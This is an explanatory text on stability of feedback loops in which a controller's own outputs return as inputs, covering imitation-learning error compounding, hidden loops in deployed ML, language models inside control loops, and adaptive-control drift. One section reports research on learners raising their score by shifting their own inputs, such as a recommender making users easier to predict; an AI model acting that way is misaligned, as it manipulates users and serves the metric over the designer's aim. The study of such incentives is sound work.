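In the running example, the plant is x' = 1.2x + u and the controller applies u = −0.7x. Suppose now that a record of the controller's last output, z, leaks into its observation, so that it reads x + cz instead of x. The output becomes u = −0.7(x + cz), and that output is the next value of z. The loop is therefore

x' = 0.5x − 0.7cz,
z' = −0.7x − 0.7cz.

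The pair (x, z) is the augmented state, and its update matrix is [[0.5, −0.7c], [−0.7, −0.7c]]. The loop is stable exactly when both eigenvalues of this matrix are smaller than 1 in absolute value. The eigenvalues are the roots of λ² − (0.5 − 0.7c)λ − 0.84c = 0. They meet this condition if 0.84|c| < 1 and 1.54c < 1.5, which puts c between about −1.19 and 0.97.

At c = 0.5 the eigenvalues are 0.73 and −0.58, so the loop still settles, but more slowly than without the log. From x = 8 with no previous output, x goes to 4, 3.96, 2.27 and 2.00, compared with 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 without the log.

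The old certificate, V = x², fails even though the system is still stable. If x = 0 and z = 1, the controller reads 0.5 and applies −0.35, which moves x to −0.35 and raises V from 0 to about 0.12. Any other function of x alone would fail too, because a certificate must be zero at x = 0 and positive at x = −0.35.

A quadratic function of both variables restores the proof. Take V = 1.4x² + z². At c = 0.5, the two terms of its next value are

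1.4(0.5x − 0.35z)² = 0.35x² − 0.49xz + 0.1715z²,
(−0.7x − 0.35z)² = 0.49x² + 0.49xz + 0.1225z².

The xz terms cancel, leaving 0.84x² + 0.294z². This is at most 60 per cent of V, so V falls by at least 40 per cent at every step, even when x moves away from zero.

The products cancel for any c, so the next value of V is always 0.84x² + 1.176c²z². V therefore falls whenever c is between −0.92 and 0.92, even if c changes from one step to the next. The loop is also stable for a fixed c between 0.92 and 0.97, but proving this requires a different quadratic function, which comes from solving the matrix equation for linear loops.

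At c = 1 one eigenvalue is −1.02, so the loop diverges, but slowly enough that a test could easily miss it. From x = 8 with no previous output, the deviation stays below 8 for the next 80 steps before exceeding it. Under x' = 0.5x, the deviation would halve at every step.

A log can also make the loop settle faster. At c = −0.1 both eigenvalues have size 0.29, whereas the larger eigenvalue was 0.5 without the log. Whether the log helps depends on the sign and size of the feedback, and the original certificate contains no information about either.

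A longer log needs more variables, which make verification slower. A controller that reads its last ten outputs separately needs ten extra ones.

### Memory inside the controller

The same method works for a neural network with internal memory. In *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, Ger and Barak (2025) studied a recurrent network of 100 neurons that pushes a mass towards a target and observes the mass's position but not its velocity. For a linear version of the network, they combined the mass's state and the network's hidden state into one vector. The eigenvalues of the matrix that describes how this vector evolves determine whether the loop is stable.

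The network's own eigenvalues can suggest stability even when the network and mass together are unstable. Early in training, the network has learned to push against the position but barely uses its memory, so on its own, any input would fade from its state almost at once. When it is connected to the mass, the swings grow because a push that depends only on position does not damp the velocity. The training loss then plateaus until the network's memory carries information about velocity. As the plateau ends, the largest eigenvalues of the combined system fall below 1 in magnitude.

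Ger and Barak also trained an identical network to imitate a working one on random inputs, with no mass attached. Its imitation error fell gradually, but when they connected it to the mass at different points in training, performance got much worse before it improved. Evidently, small imitation errors can have large effects once the loop is closed.

A controller may change much more than its memory. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, propose an augmented state for AI agents that also includes the controller's parameters, the choice of controller, the arrangement of software tools and the current goal. Their sufficient condition for stability starts from the rate γ at which V falls when only the plant and the memory change. Parameter updates, goal changes and delays each reduce this rate, and each switch to another controller can multiply V by up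 to ν. With γ = 0.5 per second and ν = 2, the condition requires switches to be at least 1.4 seconds apart on average. If parameter updates reduce the rate from 0.5 to 0.2 per second, the minimum rises to 3.5 seconds. Certifying each mechanism separately would miss this interaction, because they all reduce the same stability margin.

Eslami and Yu report a simulation in which rapid switching makes the loop unstable, but this cannot happen with the matrices they print. A language model sets the threshold for switching between two stabilising controllers, and V = 0.8x₁² − 1.4x₁x₂ + x₂² decreases under both, so the state must converge however quickly they alternate. Switching between other stable rules can cause divergence, as in the earlier example, where the state quadruples every two steps. The budget also depends on constants that Eslami and Yu acknowledge may be hard to establish when a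 language model makes the decisions.

### When a learner copies its own log

So far the controller has used its log in a known way, but training may determine how much a learned controller relies on it. In imitation learning, a program learns to control a plant from recordings of an expert, usually a person. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns to stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always braking at the next, so the previous action predicts the next one very well. Once the car drives itself, the previous action is its own, so if it brakes by mistake, it observes that it has just braked and keeps braking.

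The running example shows how completely the recordings can hide this problem. Suppose the expert is the controller with gain 0.7, and the learner sees both x and the last output z. In the recordings x halves at every step, and so does the output. The rules u = −0.7x and u = 0.5z therefore fit equally well, as does any mixture of them,

u = −0.7(1 − s)x + 0.5sz,

where s is the share taken from the log. All of these have zero error on the recordings, but in operation the loop has eigenvalues 0.5 and 1.2s. It is unstable when s is above 5/6. At s = 1 the controller ignores the plant altogether, and any disturbance grows by a fifth at each step, as it would without control.

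*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that even without an explicit log of past actions, a network can often work out the previous one from the last two camera frames. It suggests that copying arises when this is easy and the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time. The problem has persisted. *BPP* (2026) reports that most high-performing robot controllers use only the current observation, because adding past ones often makes them worse. It proposes giving the controller a few meaningful past frames instead of the whole history.

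Researchers disagree about the cause. Some describe it as causal confusion, meaning the learner mistakes a correlate of the expert's action for its cause. Spencer and colleagues argue that if the learner observes everything relevant, there is no hidden cause to confuse it, and the problem is limited data or a model that cannot represent the expert. The running example supports them, at least for that case, because a single disturbance in the recordings would change x without changing z, and then only s = 0 would fit.

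One proposed approach is to correct the learner with a simulator, which shows what states its own actions lead to. This requires the expert to visit every state the learner might reach, at least occasionally. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) studies the harder case in which the learner lacks information that the expert had, and proves that interaction with the environment is then necessary and sufficient to prevent compounding errors and the accompanying copying. The two results are compatible because using a simulator is a form of interaction.

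### Imitation errors that return through the plant

Even without a log, a learner's mistakes affect its later observations through the plant, because each one moves the state to somewhere the recordings may not cover. For a learner that chooses among separate actions, such as braking or not, Spencer and colleagues cite the standard result that an error rate of ε can lead to a loss of up to T²ε over T steps, compared with Tε if the expert can correct the learner in the states it visits. With an error rate of one in a thousand over 100 steps, these bounds are 10 and 0.1.

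Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that continuous actions are worse. Their learner receives recordings, each H steps long, and has no further access to the expert or the plant. Conditions are otherwise favourable, because the plant and the expert are smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is.

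In some constructed problems of this kind, a learner can match the expert's actions on the recorded states to within about ε, but its extra cost in operation over H steps is at least a constant times 1.05ᴴε, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 130. This lower bound holds for any learning method that returns a smooth controller using only the current state, even if the controller adds noise of a fixed kind.

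The proof uses two plants that look identical in the recordings. Each has two state variables, x and y, and two inputs. With one choice of the construction's parameter, plant A is

x' = 1.2x + 0.3y + u₁, y' = −0.3x + 0.6y + u₂,

and plant B is

x' = −0.95x + 0.3y + u₁, y' = 0.6y + u₂.

Both plants are stable without control. In plant A, x alone would grow by a fifth at each step, like the plant in the running example, but its coupling to y stabilizes it. The expert for plant A applies u₁ = −1.2x − 0.3y and u₂ = 0.3x, while the expert for plant B applies u₁ = 0.95x − 0.3y and u₂ = 0. In one step, each expert brings its own plant's x to zero and multiplies y by 0.6.

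If every recording starts with x = 0, then x stays at 0 and both experts apply u₁ = −0.3y. A linear learner that copies this must use u₁ = ax − 0.3y for some a that the recordings do not determine. The term −0.3y cancels the coupling that kept plant A stable, so x is now multiplied at each step by 1.2 + a in plant A and by −0.95 + a in plant B. Plant A is stable only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and plant B only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of a stabilises both. Even the best compromise, a = −0.125, makes any error in x grow by 7.5 per cent per step. Applying no control would be safe, but it wouldn't imitate the expert.

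Simchowitz and colleagues supply the initial error by adding a separate region where the expert's action follows a complicated curve. The learner can fit the curve only approximately, and its error there pushes x away from zero.

The difficulty arises because the learner does not know which plant it has. If it did, it could consider only controllers that stabilise that plant. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if disturbances die out exponentially under the learned controller, its extra cost is at most a constant times its imitation error, however long it runs. Proving this stability on the actual plant therefore gives a guarantee that low imitation error alone does not. The stability required is closer to contraction than to an ordinary Lyapunov condition, because any two trajectories must approach each other, not just converge to the target.

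A stronger result holds for plants that are unstable without control. With enough state variables, the extra cost can grow like 2ᴴ, again up to a ceiling, for every method that learns only from the recordings, even if its controller has memory.

In experiments on the stable construction, an ordinary learner's imitation error fell during training, but the learner performed worse in operation. Random inputs outperformed every learned controller that chose one action at a time, because the plant was stable and random inputs did not systematically push it off course.

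### Remedies for compounding errors

One remedy is action chunking, in which the controller plans several actions from one observation and carries them out before observing again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that this works if the plant is stable without control. While a chunk runs, the controller cannot react to its own errors and amplify them, and those errors shrink because the plant is stable. With long enough chunks, the error in operation is at most a constant times the imitation error, and the constant does not depend on the length of the task. The controller must carry out the whole chunk, since planning several actions and using only the first does not help.

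The same method would make the running example worse, because that plant multiplies any error by 1.2 at each step without control. Over a chunk of eight actions, an error would grow to 4.3 times its size. Zhang and colleagues note that robot arms often avoid this problem because a fast inner controller already holds the arm at the position the learned controller commands. The learned controller is then controlling a stable plant.

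If the plant is unstable, the recordings themselves have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions as the plant carries them out, but record the actions the expert intended, so the recordings show how the expert recovers. In the two-plant example, a nudge that moves x to 0.1 while y is 0 makes the expert for plant A apply −0.12 and the expert for plant B apply 0.095, so the learner can identify its plant. The method requires smooth dynamics and an expert who can stabilise the plant. It also needs some recordings without noise, because noise shifts the trajectories of a nonlinear plant, and a learner trained only on shifted trajectories may keep an error that better fitting cannot remove.

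Simchowitz and colleagues describe controllers that their result doesn't cover, using a simpler plant, x' = ±1.2x + u, where the learner doesn't know the sign (they allow any growth factor above 1). No fixed gain stabilises both versions, but a controller that alternates between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x brings x to zero within two steps, because one of the two must be right. If the wrong one comes first, x grows to 2.4 times its size before it reaches zero. A controller with memory can instead work out the sign from how the plant responded to its last action. This controller relies on the log path, which is also part of the state, so a certificate has to include it.

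### Feedback loops in deployed software

In a laboratory, the designer usually knows which return paths exist, but much of the concern about learned systems comes from software where nobody has a complete list of them. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), distinguish direct feedback loops from hidden ones. In a direct loop, a model influences which data it will later train on. The theoretically correct response is to use bandit algorithms, which deliberately try uncertain options, but these may not scale to the number of options in a real product. Sculley and colleagues suggest making some choices at random or keeping part of the data out of the model's influence.

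In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world. One system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. If either changes, users click differently, and the other system learns from those clicks. The systems can belong to different companies. For example, a bug in one firm's share-trading model can change the prices that another firm's model reads.

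Certifying two systems separately does not guarantee that they are stable together. Suppose two loops follow x' = 0.5x + 0.6y and y' = 0.5y + 0.6x, and each team treats the other's variable as a fixed outside input. Each loop then converges, and x² and y² are valid certificates when that input is zero. But when the loops are connected, x + y grows by 10 per cent at every step. The small-gain test in the next section can rule out such growth without a full analysis of the combined system.

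Logs can also create hidden loops. Sculley and colleagues describe "undeclared consumers", which are systems that read a model's predictions from a file or log without the model owners' knowledge. If one of these systems influences the model's later inputs, it creates a hidden return path. Augmenting the state repairs a proof only for known return paths, so access controls on logs help by preventing some of the unknown ones, which a certificate cannot do. Sculley and colleagues add that loops are harder to detect when they act gradually, for instance because engineers rarely update the model.

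### When shifting the inputs pays

A return path can disturb a learner, but it can also sometimes let the learner score better by changing its own inputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs that its own behaviour causes. For example, a recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by making its users easier to predict, which it might do by driving some of them away or changing what the others like. Most supervised learning treats the data as independent draws from a fixed distribution, which rules out such influence.

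These shifts are not always harmful. A collision warning is meant to make its own prediction false by changing what drivers do. Krueger and colleagues are concerned with shifts that raise the score without serving the designer's aim. They call the incentive for such a shift hidden if the learner doesn't act on it, and they warn that changing the training method can reveal it.

Krueger and colleagues built a small test of this feedback. A program predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But whenever it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Guessing high therefore increases the current error but reduces the next one. Ordinary gradient descent responds only to the current error, so the program learns to guess zero. Without changing the measure of success, they then added population-based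 training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Learners that happened to guess high tended to face easier numbers and so were copied, which could lead to high rates of failure on the test.

In a simulated news recommender, the same training method made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further, and it changed the user base more for the same level of accuracy. The simulated users were programmed to react to recommendations, so the experiment doesn't measure how strongly real readers react, but it shows that a change in training alone can strengthen an existing loop. A certificate that treats the users as a fixed plant would not account for this. Treating their reactions as random noise would also be unsafe, because selection favours the reactions that raise the score.

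Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner between several copies of the environment, so that it would not benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the small tests but not in the simulated recommender.

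## When can returning outputs be treated as a bounded disturbance?

To augment the state, an engineer needs a model of whatever the outputs change, and often there is none. An engineer can easily write down how a log stores the last output, but not how readers will react to a recommender. The usual alternative is to keep the original state and treat the feedback from the outputs as a disturbance that can take any value up to some limit. Control theory has good tools for showing that a loop tolerates disturbances of a given size. Justifying the limit is harder, because the feedback depends on what the loop does.

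### Input-to-state stability

The disturbed loop x' = 0.5x + d, with d never larger than D in size, converges to a band within 2D of zero because

|x(t)| ≤ 0.5ᵗ·|x(0)| + 2D.

Input-to-state stability is the general form of this property:

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(D).

Here β shrinks to zero as time passes, and the gain γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. Eduardo Sontag, who introduced the definition in 1989, explains it informally as small inputs leading to small outputs with little overshoot. *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (Mironchenko, 2024) calls it the dominant notion of stability in nonlinear control.

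The Lyapunov form adds one term to the usual decrease condition:

V(x') − V(x) ≤ −α(V(x)) + ξ(|d|),

where α and ξ are increasing functions that start at zero. In the example, V = |x| changes by at most −0.5|x| + |d|, so it falls whenever |x| is more than twice |d|. Closer to the target it may rise. Mironchenko cites a theorem of Sontag and Wang that, in continuous time, a system with smooth enough equations is input-to-state stable exactly when such a V exists. *Input-to-state stability for discrete-time nonlinear systems* establishes the corresponding result for loops that run in steps.

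Dashkovskiy (2025) points out in *Introduction to input-to-state stability* that an ordinary certificate for the undisturbed loop is enough if the loop is linear, but not in general. In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese give a system in which x changes at the rate −x + eˣd. Without a disturbance, x decays to zero from any starting point, but with a constant d = 1 it grows without bound because eˣ is always larger than x. The state can also grow without bound in the loop with limited control. A constant disturbance of 0.7 moves the state from zero to 1.4 and holds it there, but a disturbance of 0.75 pushes it past the point where the controller reaches its limit, and it then keeps growing.

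### The small-gain theorem

Suppose the disturbance comes from the loop's own output, the output is at most g times as large as the disturbance, and the return path sends back a disturbance at most h times as large as the output. The loop gain is then gh. In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, Zames (1966) proved the small-gain theorem, which guarantees that the loop stays bounded if the loop gain is less than one.

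The idea of the proof is to add up the trips round the loop. Let a be the largest output that the starting state and any outside noise would cause if someone cut the return path. After one trip, this output contributes at most gh·a more, after two trips (gh)²·a, and so on. The total is at most

a(1 + gh + (gh)² + …) = a/(1 − gh).

In a nonlinear loop the contributions do not simply add, but an inequality gives the same bound. If M is the size of the output, then M ≤ a + gh·M, so M ≤ a/(1 − gh). Subtracting gh·M from both sides is valid only if M is finite, which is what the proof is supposed to show. We therefore apply the inequality to only the first T steps, where M is finite. The resulting bound does not depend on T, so it holds for all time.

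The two loops from the previous section, x' = 0.5x + 0.6y and y' = 0.5y + 0.6x, settle separately but grow by 10 per cent per step when connected. Each can multiply the peak of the other's signal by 0.6/(1 − 0.5) = 1.2, so the loop gain is 1.44 and the theorem does not guarantee stability. If the two teams cut both couplings to 0.4, the loop gain would be 0.64 and the connected system would settle. To check this, each team needs only the gain of the other's loop, not a full model of it.

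For some systems no such number exists. In an example from Mironchenko, y changes at the rate −y and x changes at the rate −x + yx². Each variable settles to zero if the other is held at zero. But starting from x = 3 and y = 1, x becomes infinite after about 0.55 units of time, even though y shrinks throughout. The effect of y on x is multiplied by x², so a limit on y alone does not limit that effect.

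In *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994) extended the theorem to gains that vary with the size of the signal. Roughly, the extended theorem requires one trip round the loop to shrink a signal of any size. If the trip shrinks only large signals, the loop may never settle, but its signals still end up in a bounded region, which they call practical stability.

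### Two ways to measure the log's gain

In the log example, the controller reads x + cz, where z is its last output. Treating the term cz as a disturbance w gives

x' = 0.5x − 0.7w, u = −0.7x − 0.7w.

The return path multiplies u by c and delays it by one step. That leaves the gain from w to u, which depends on how we measure signal size.

One measure of a signal is its peak, the largest absolute value it ever takes. If w is 1 for a single step and 0 afterwards, the outputs are −0.7, 0.49, 0.245 and so on, halving each time after the second. Their absolute values add up to 0.7 + 0.98 = 1.68. *The ℓ∞ induced norm* (2008), a set of lecture notes, proves that this sum is the largest factor by which a linear system can raise the peak. In the worst case here, w stays at 1 until x settles at −1.4 and then switches to −1, so the controller reads −2.4 and applies 1.68. The theorem therefore guarantees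 stability if 1.68|c| < 1, which means |c| < 0.595.

The bound on the output can be very loose. At c = 0.5 the loop gain is 0.84. Starting from x = 8 with no previous output, the largest output without the log would be 5.6, so the theorem limits the output with the log to 5.6/(1 − 0.84) = 35, but the actual output never exceeds 5.6.

The other common measure of a signal is its energy, the sum of its squared values, and its size is then the square root of that sum. *Input–Output Stability* (Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2011) explains that, under this measure, the gain of a stable linear system is the largest factor by which it can amplify any steady oscillation. Here the oscillation amplified most is a w that alternates between 1 and −1, which produces outputs of size 1.54/1.5, or about 1.027. A constant w of 1 produces an output of only 0.28. The condition becomes |c| < 0.974, and it also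 covers a c that changes from step to step, provided |c| stays within a fixed limit below 0.974. A discrete-time signal with finite energy must die out, so the loop settles.

For linear systems like this one, the energy gain is never larger than the peak gain, so the energy test covers at least as many values of c. The peak measure is still useful because noise that never stops has infinite energy, so only a bound on peaks can limit how far it pushes the state.

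### What the test leaves out

With a one-step delay, the log example is stable for c between about −1.19 and 0.974. The energy test gives the upper limit exactly but does not cover the stable values below −0.974, because it uses only the size of the returning signal, not its sign. At c = 0.974, an alternating signal returns one step later with exactly the size and sign needed to sustain it, while at c = −0.974 it returns with the opposite sign and partly cancels itself.

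A loop can therefore fail the test and still be stable. The two coupled loops are another example when one coupling is 0.6 and the other is −0.6. The loop gain is still 1.44, but the distance from the target shrinks by about 22 per cent per step.

A delay changes when a signal returns but not its size, so the guarantee holds for any delay. The true range of stable c does depend on the delay. If the log returns the output from two steps ago instead of one, an alternating signal comes back with the opposite sign, so negative values of c now reinforce it.

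| | Lowest c | Highest c |
|---|---|---|
| Peak test, any delay | −0.595 | 0.595 |
| Energy test, any delay | −0.974 | 0.974 |
| True range, one-step delay | −1.19 | 0.974 |
| True range, two-step delay | −0.974 | 1.01 |

At c = −1.1, a stable loop becomes unstable if the log arrives one step later. An engineer who doesn't know the delay cannot safely let c go beyond ±0.974, so in that situation the energy test's limit is no stricter than necessary. A longer delay can still make the loop settle more slowly, because each trip around the loop takes longer.

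### Measuring the bound while the loop behaves well

Now suppose c is 1, but nobody knows this or knows about the log. Engineers see only an unexplained error w in the controller's reading. They start the loop at x = 8, record 25 steps and find that w never exceeds 5.6. Since x' = 0.5x − 0.7w, they calculate that the state must end up within 1.4 × 5.6 = 7.84 of the target.

The arithmetic is right, but at c = 1 the loop slowly diverges, so the state eventually leaves that band. The error was small during the test only because the outputs had not yet grown. A 40-step test would give a larger bound on w, but that bound would eventually fail too. In this loop, assuming that w stays bounded forever amounts to assuming that the outputs stay bounded, which is what the engineers wanted to prove.

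Closed-loop data can also bias standard methods for estimating the plant, because sensor noise affects the controller's next input and so makes inputs and noise correlated. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni et al., 2026) addresses this with neural models that are guaranteed to be stable when connected to the controller that collected the data. But it assumes that the real loop was stable during collection, so its guarantee cannot be used to prove that stability.

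### Breaking the circle

An invariant region, which the loop cannot leave once inside, removes the circularity. The bound on the disturbance must hold at every state in the region, including states never reached in testing, and it must guarantee that the next state is also in the region. If the loop starts inside the region, it follows by induction that the loop stays there and the bound holds at every step.

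For the log with c = 0.5, if |x| ≤ 10 and |z| ≤ 12, the returning term 0.5z is at most 6 in size. The next x is then at most 5 + 4.2 = 9.2 in size, and the next z at most 7 + 4.2 = 11.2, so a loop that starts in this box never leaves it. A box that shrinks in this way exists exactly when 1.68|c| < 1, the same condition as the peak test.

The method also works for an error with no known formula, if the error can be bounded over a whole region. Suppose x' = 0.5x + d, where |d| ≤ 0.3 whenever |x| ≤ 1. From any state in this region, the next state is at most 0.8 in size, so the state stays in the region and the bound on d continues to hold. If the bound were 0.6, the state could reach 1.1, which is outside the region where the bound is known, and the proof would fail.

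Designers can also enforce a bound by having the controller clip each log entry to between −1 and 1 before using it. Then w never exceeds |c|. Even at c = 1, the state ends up within 1.4 of the target, although it may never settle.

Mironchenko describes Paulo Tabuada's more refined version, which covers controllers that act on an old measurement until they receive a new one. The gap e between the old measurement and the current state acts as a disturbance. The system takes a new measurement whenever this gap becomes too large relative to the state. In the running example, |x'| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.7|e|, so keeping |e| below half of |x| makes the state shrink by at least 15 per cent per step. Because the permitted gap shrinks with the state, the loop converges to the target, not just to a band around it.

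None of this helps if the return path runs through people or software and nobody can bound their response over a region or cap their effect. Tests then cover only the outputs tried so far. For example, a trading program's small trades might cause only small price reactions for months, but records of those trades contain little evidence about how the market would react to larger ones.

### Language models as a disturbance

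Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems in which a language model influences a physical controller or a network. They recommend using the model as a slow supervisor that sets targets, limits or other parameters every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller with a stability proof runs the plant. Most of the model's faults then resemble familiar ones. Slow responses act as delays, and failed calls act as lost messages, after which the controller keeps its previous parameters. Du and Chan treat hallucinations, which are plausible but wrong outputs, as a bounded disturbance.

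Du and Chan write the model's parameter choice as θ = θ\* + δ, where θ\* is the ideal choice and δ is the error. They assume that |δ| exceeds any given ε with probability at most β(ε). If the controller's output changes by at most L times the change in θ, the error disturbs the plant by at most L|δ|. An input-to-state stable loop should then end up in a band whose width depends on the model's error and the time between calls. They call this "a design template, not a theorem".

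Whether the template fits depends on which parameter the model sets. If the model sets the target r in the running example, the loop is x' = 0.5x + 0.5r, and an error δ in the target moves the state by at most |δ|. But Du and Chan also list controller gains among the parameters. An error δ in the gain adds a disturbance δx, which grows with the state, so no single bound L holds for all x. If the model sets the gain to 0.1 instead of 0.7, the loop becomes x' = 1.1x, and the state no longer stays within any band.

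A bound that holds only with high probability is also not enough for input-to-state stability, because the limit D in the definition must cover the largest disturbance that ever occurs. If each call independently has a one in a thousand chance of an error above D, then at one call per minute the chance of at least one such error in a day is about 76 per cent. The designer then needs either a stochastic stability proof or a filter that caps the effect of every error.

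The most serious problem is that the error may arise inside the loop. In Du and Chan's own formulation, the model's input can include event logs and earlier interactions, so one error can make the next more likely. If so, an error rate measured while the plant runs normally has the same flaw as the 25-step test.

The strongest proofs in the survey apply where the language model is no longer in the loop. For example, LLM4PLC generates code for industrial controllers, and conventional tools verify the code before the plant runs it. SayCan, a robot planner, has a weaker safeguard. While the robot is running, it filters the language model's suggestions using a learned estimate of which actions are feasible. RT-2, which produces robot actions directly, has essentially no formal guarantee. For groups of agents, Du and Chan find safety guarantees only where a separate filter checks the language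 model's proposals, as in some drone swarms. They report almost no Lyapunov or input-to-state proofs for loops that contain a language model.

Du and Chan also acknowledge that the bound on δ is an assumption. Language models can be confident when they are wrong, so their output probabilities do not measure the true error rate. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that lets a planner ask for help when it is uncertain and guarantees how often its choices will be correct, is a partial remedy. Du and Chan conclude that no current method provides the uniform bound the stability argument needs.

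*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) proves a safety guarantee for a controller that intervenes on a language model as it generates text. The proof assumes that errors in the intervention are at most δ, and requires an extra margin equal to their largest possible effect. That effect is δ times the gain of the channel through which the controller acts. The proof assumes a bound on this gain only within a certified operating region. The guarantee holds only while the trajectory stays in that region, so it doesn't rule out the trajectory leaving it.

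## What can be guaranteed when a controller learns from data it produced itself?

The disturbance bounds above assume a fixed controller. Since the 1950s, engineers have studied adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own parameters during operation. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the early work to autopilots. High-performance aircraft fly in a wide range of conditions, and a controller with constant gains might work in only a few of them.

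### From the MIT rule to a Lyapunov proof

In 1958, Whitaker and colleagues proposed what became known as the MIT rule for updating a controller's parameters. The controller compares the plant's output with that of a reference model, a simulated system that behaves as the designer wants the plant to. While the plant is running, the controller adjusts each parameter by gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between the two outputs.

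The MIT rule can make a loop unstable, especially if there is a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters. Suppose a parameter is off by p, and each update subtracts 1.5 times the measured error. If the measurement is immediate, p becomes −0.5p, so the error halves in size at each step. If the measurement is one step old, the update is p(t+1) = p(t) − 1.5p(t−1), and the error grows by about 22 per cent per step.

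In the 1960s, several researchers began to derive the update from a Lyapunov function instead. The simplest case is a plant in continuous time, dx/dt = ax + u, where a is unknown. The controller applies u = −kx and raises its gain k at the rate dk/dt = gx², where g > 0 sets the speed of learning. Take

V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/(2g).

Its rate of change is

x(a − k)x + (k − a − 1)x² = −x².

The terms containing *a* cancel, so the controller can follow this rule without knowing *a*. *V* never rises, so *x* and *k* stay bounded. Since *k* never falls, it converges, and *x* then goes to zero.

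The gain converges to a value that depends on where the system starts. The quantity (k − a)² + gx² stays constant along every trajectory, so k ends at a + √((k₀ − a)² + gx₀²), where k₀ and x₀ are the starting values. With a = 1, g = 1 and k₀ = 0, the final gain is 2.41 from x₀ = 1 and 4.16 from x₀ = 3. Both gains stabilise the plant, but the engineer cannot determine a from either one alone. The Lyapunov function V stops falling wherever x = 0, whatever the value of k, so the proof shows that the state converges to zero but not that k converges to a particular value.

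The derivation also assumes that u pushes the state in a known direction. If the sign were reversed, raising k would make the plant more unstable, which would raise k even faster. Annaswamy and Fradkov list similar assumptions behind the general proofs, including a known limit on the plant's complexity. The cancellation also requires the unknown parameter to enter the equations linearly, so most adaptive neural-network controllers that come with a proof adjust only the weights of the network's last layer.

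### Drift and the Rohrs counterexample

Adding a constant disturbance d gives dx/dt = ax + u + d. The disturbance keeps x from settling at zero, and k rises whenever x is nonzero, so k grows without limit. Once k is large, x is close to d/(k − a), and k − a grows roughly as the cube root of 3gd²t. With g = 1 and d = 0.1, k − a reaches 10 after about 33,000 time units.

Meanwhile the state keeps getting closer to zero, so the loop seems to be improving. A high gain is harmless in this idealised plant, but delays in real plants limit how much gain they can tolerate. Even the running example, which updates in discrete steps, becomes unstable when the gain exceeds 2.2, because 1.2 − k is then below −1.

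Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that a small modeling error can cause this failure. In their best-known example, the designer's model of the plant is dy/dt = −y + 2u, and the reference model is dm/dt = −3m + 3r, where r is the command. In the real plant, u first passes through a lag with the transfer function 229/(s² + 30s + 229). The lag's response dies out about 15 times as fast as the plant's, so an engineer might reasonably leave it out of the model. The loop would be stable at any positive feedback gain without the lag, but the lag makes it unstable at gains above about 17, far above the 0.65 at which the simulations started.

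| Command r | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, but the gain drifts until the loop is unstable |
| 0 | constant, 3 | output settles for a long time, but the gain drifts until the loop is unstable |

At frequency 16.1, the loop delays an oscillation by half a cycle, so the adaptive correction reinforces the error. The drift in the last two rows does not require a particular frequency. The update multiplies the error by the measured signal and adds up the result over time. If the error and the signal contain the same oscillation, their product generally has a non-zero average, so the sum keeps growing. Rohrs and colleagues found that a smaller disturbance only postpones the instability, and that the delay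 before instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. The cube-root formula above gives the same dependence on d.

Rohrs et al. concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) describes their counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. He discusses it alongside other failures that the field has since explained and found remedies for.

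### Dead zones, leakage and projection

Most of the remedies change the update rule so that the gain cannot drift. A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small enough for a disturbance to explain. Leakage, also called σ-modification, constantly pulls the gain back towards zero, much as regularisation does in machine learning. Projection keeps the gain within fixed limits. The table shows each remedy applied to the plant dx/dt = x + u + d, with g = 1 and a starting gain of zero.

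| Update rule | Final gain, d = 0.1 | Final x, d = 0.1 | Final x, d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dk/dt = x² | grows without limit | approaches 0 | 0 |
| Dead zone: no update while \|x\| < 0.05 | 3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Leakage: dk/dt = x² − 0.01k | 1.75 | 0.13 | 0.1 in size |
| Projection: k at most 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0 |

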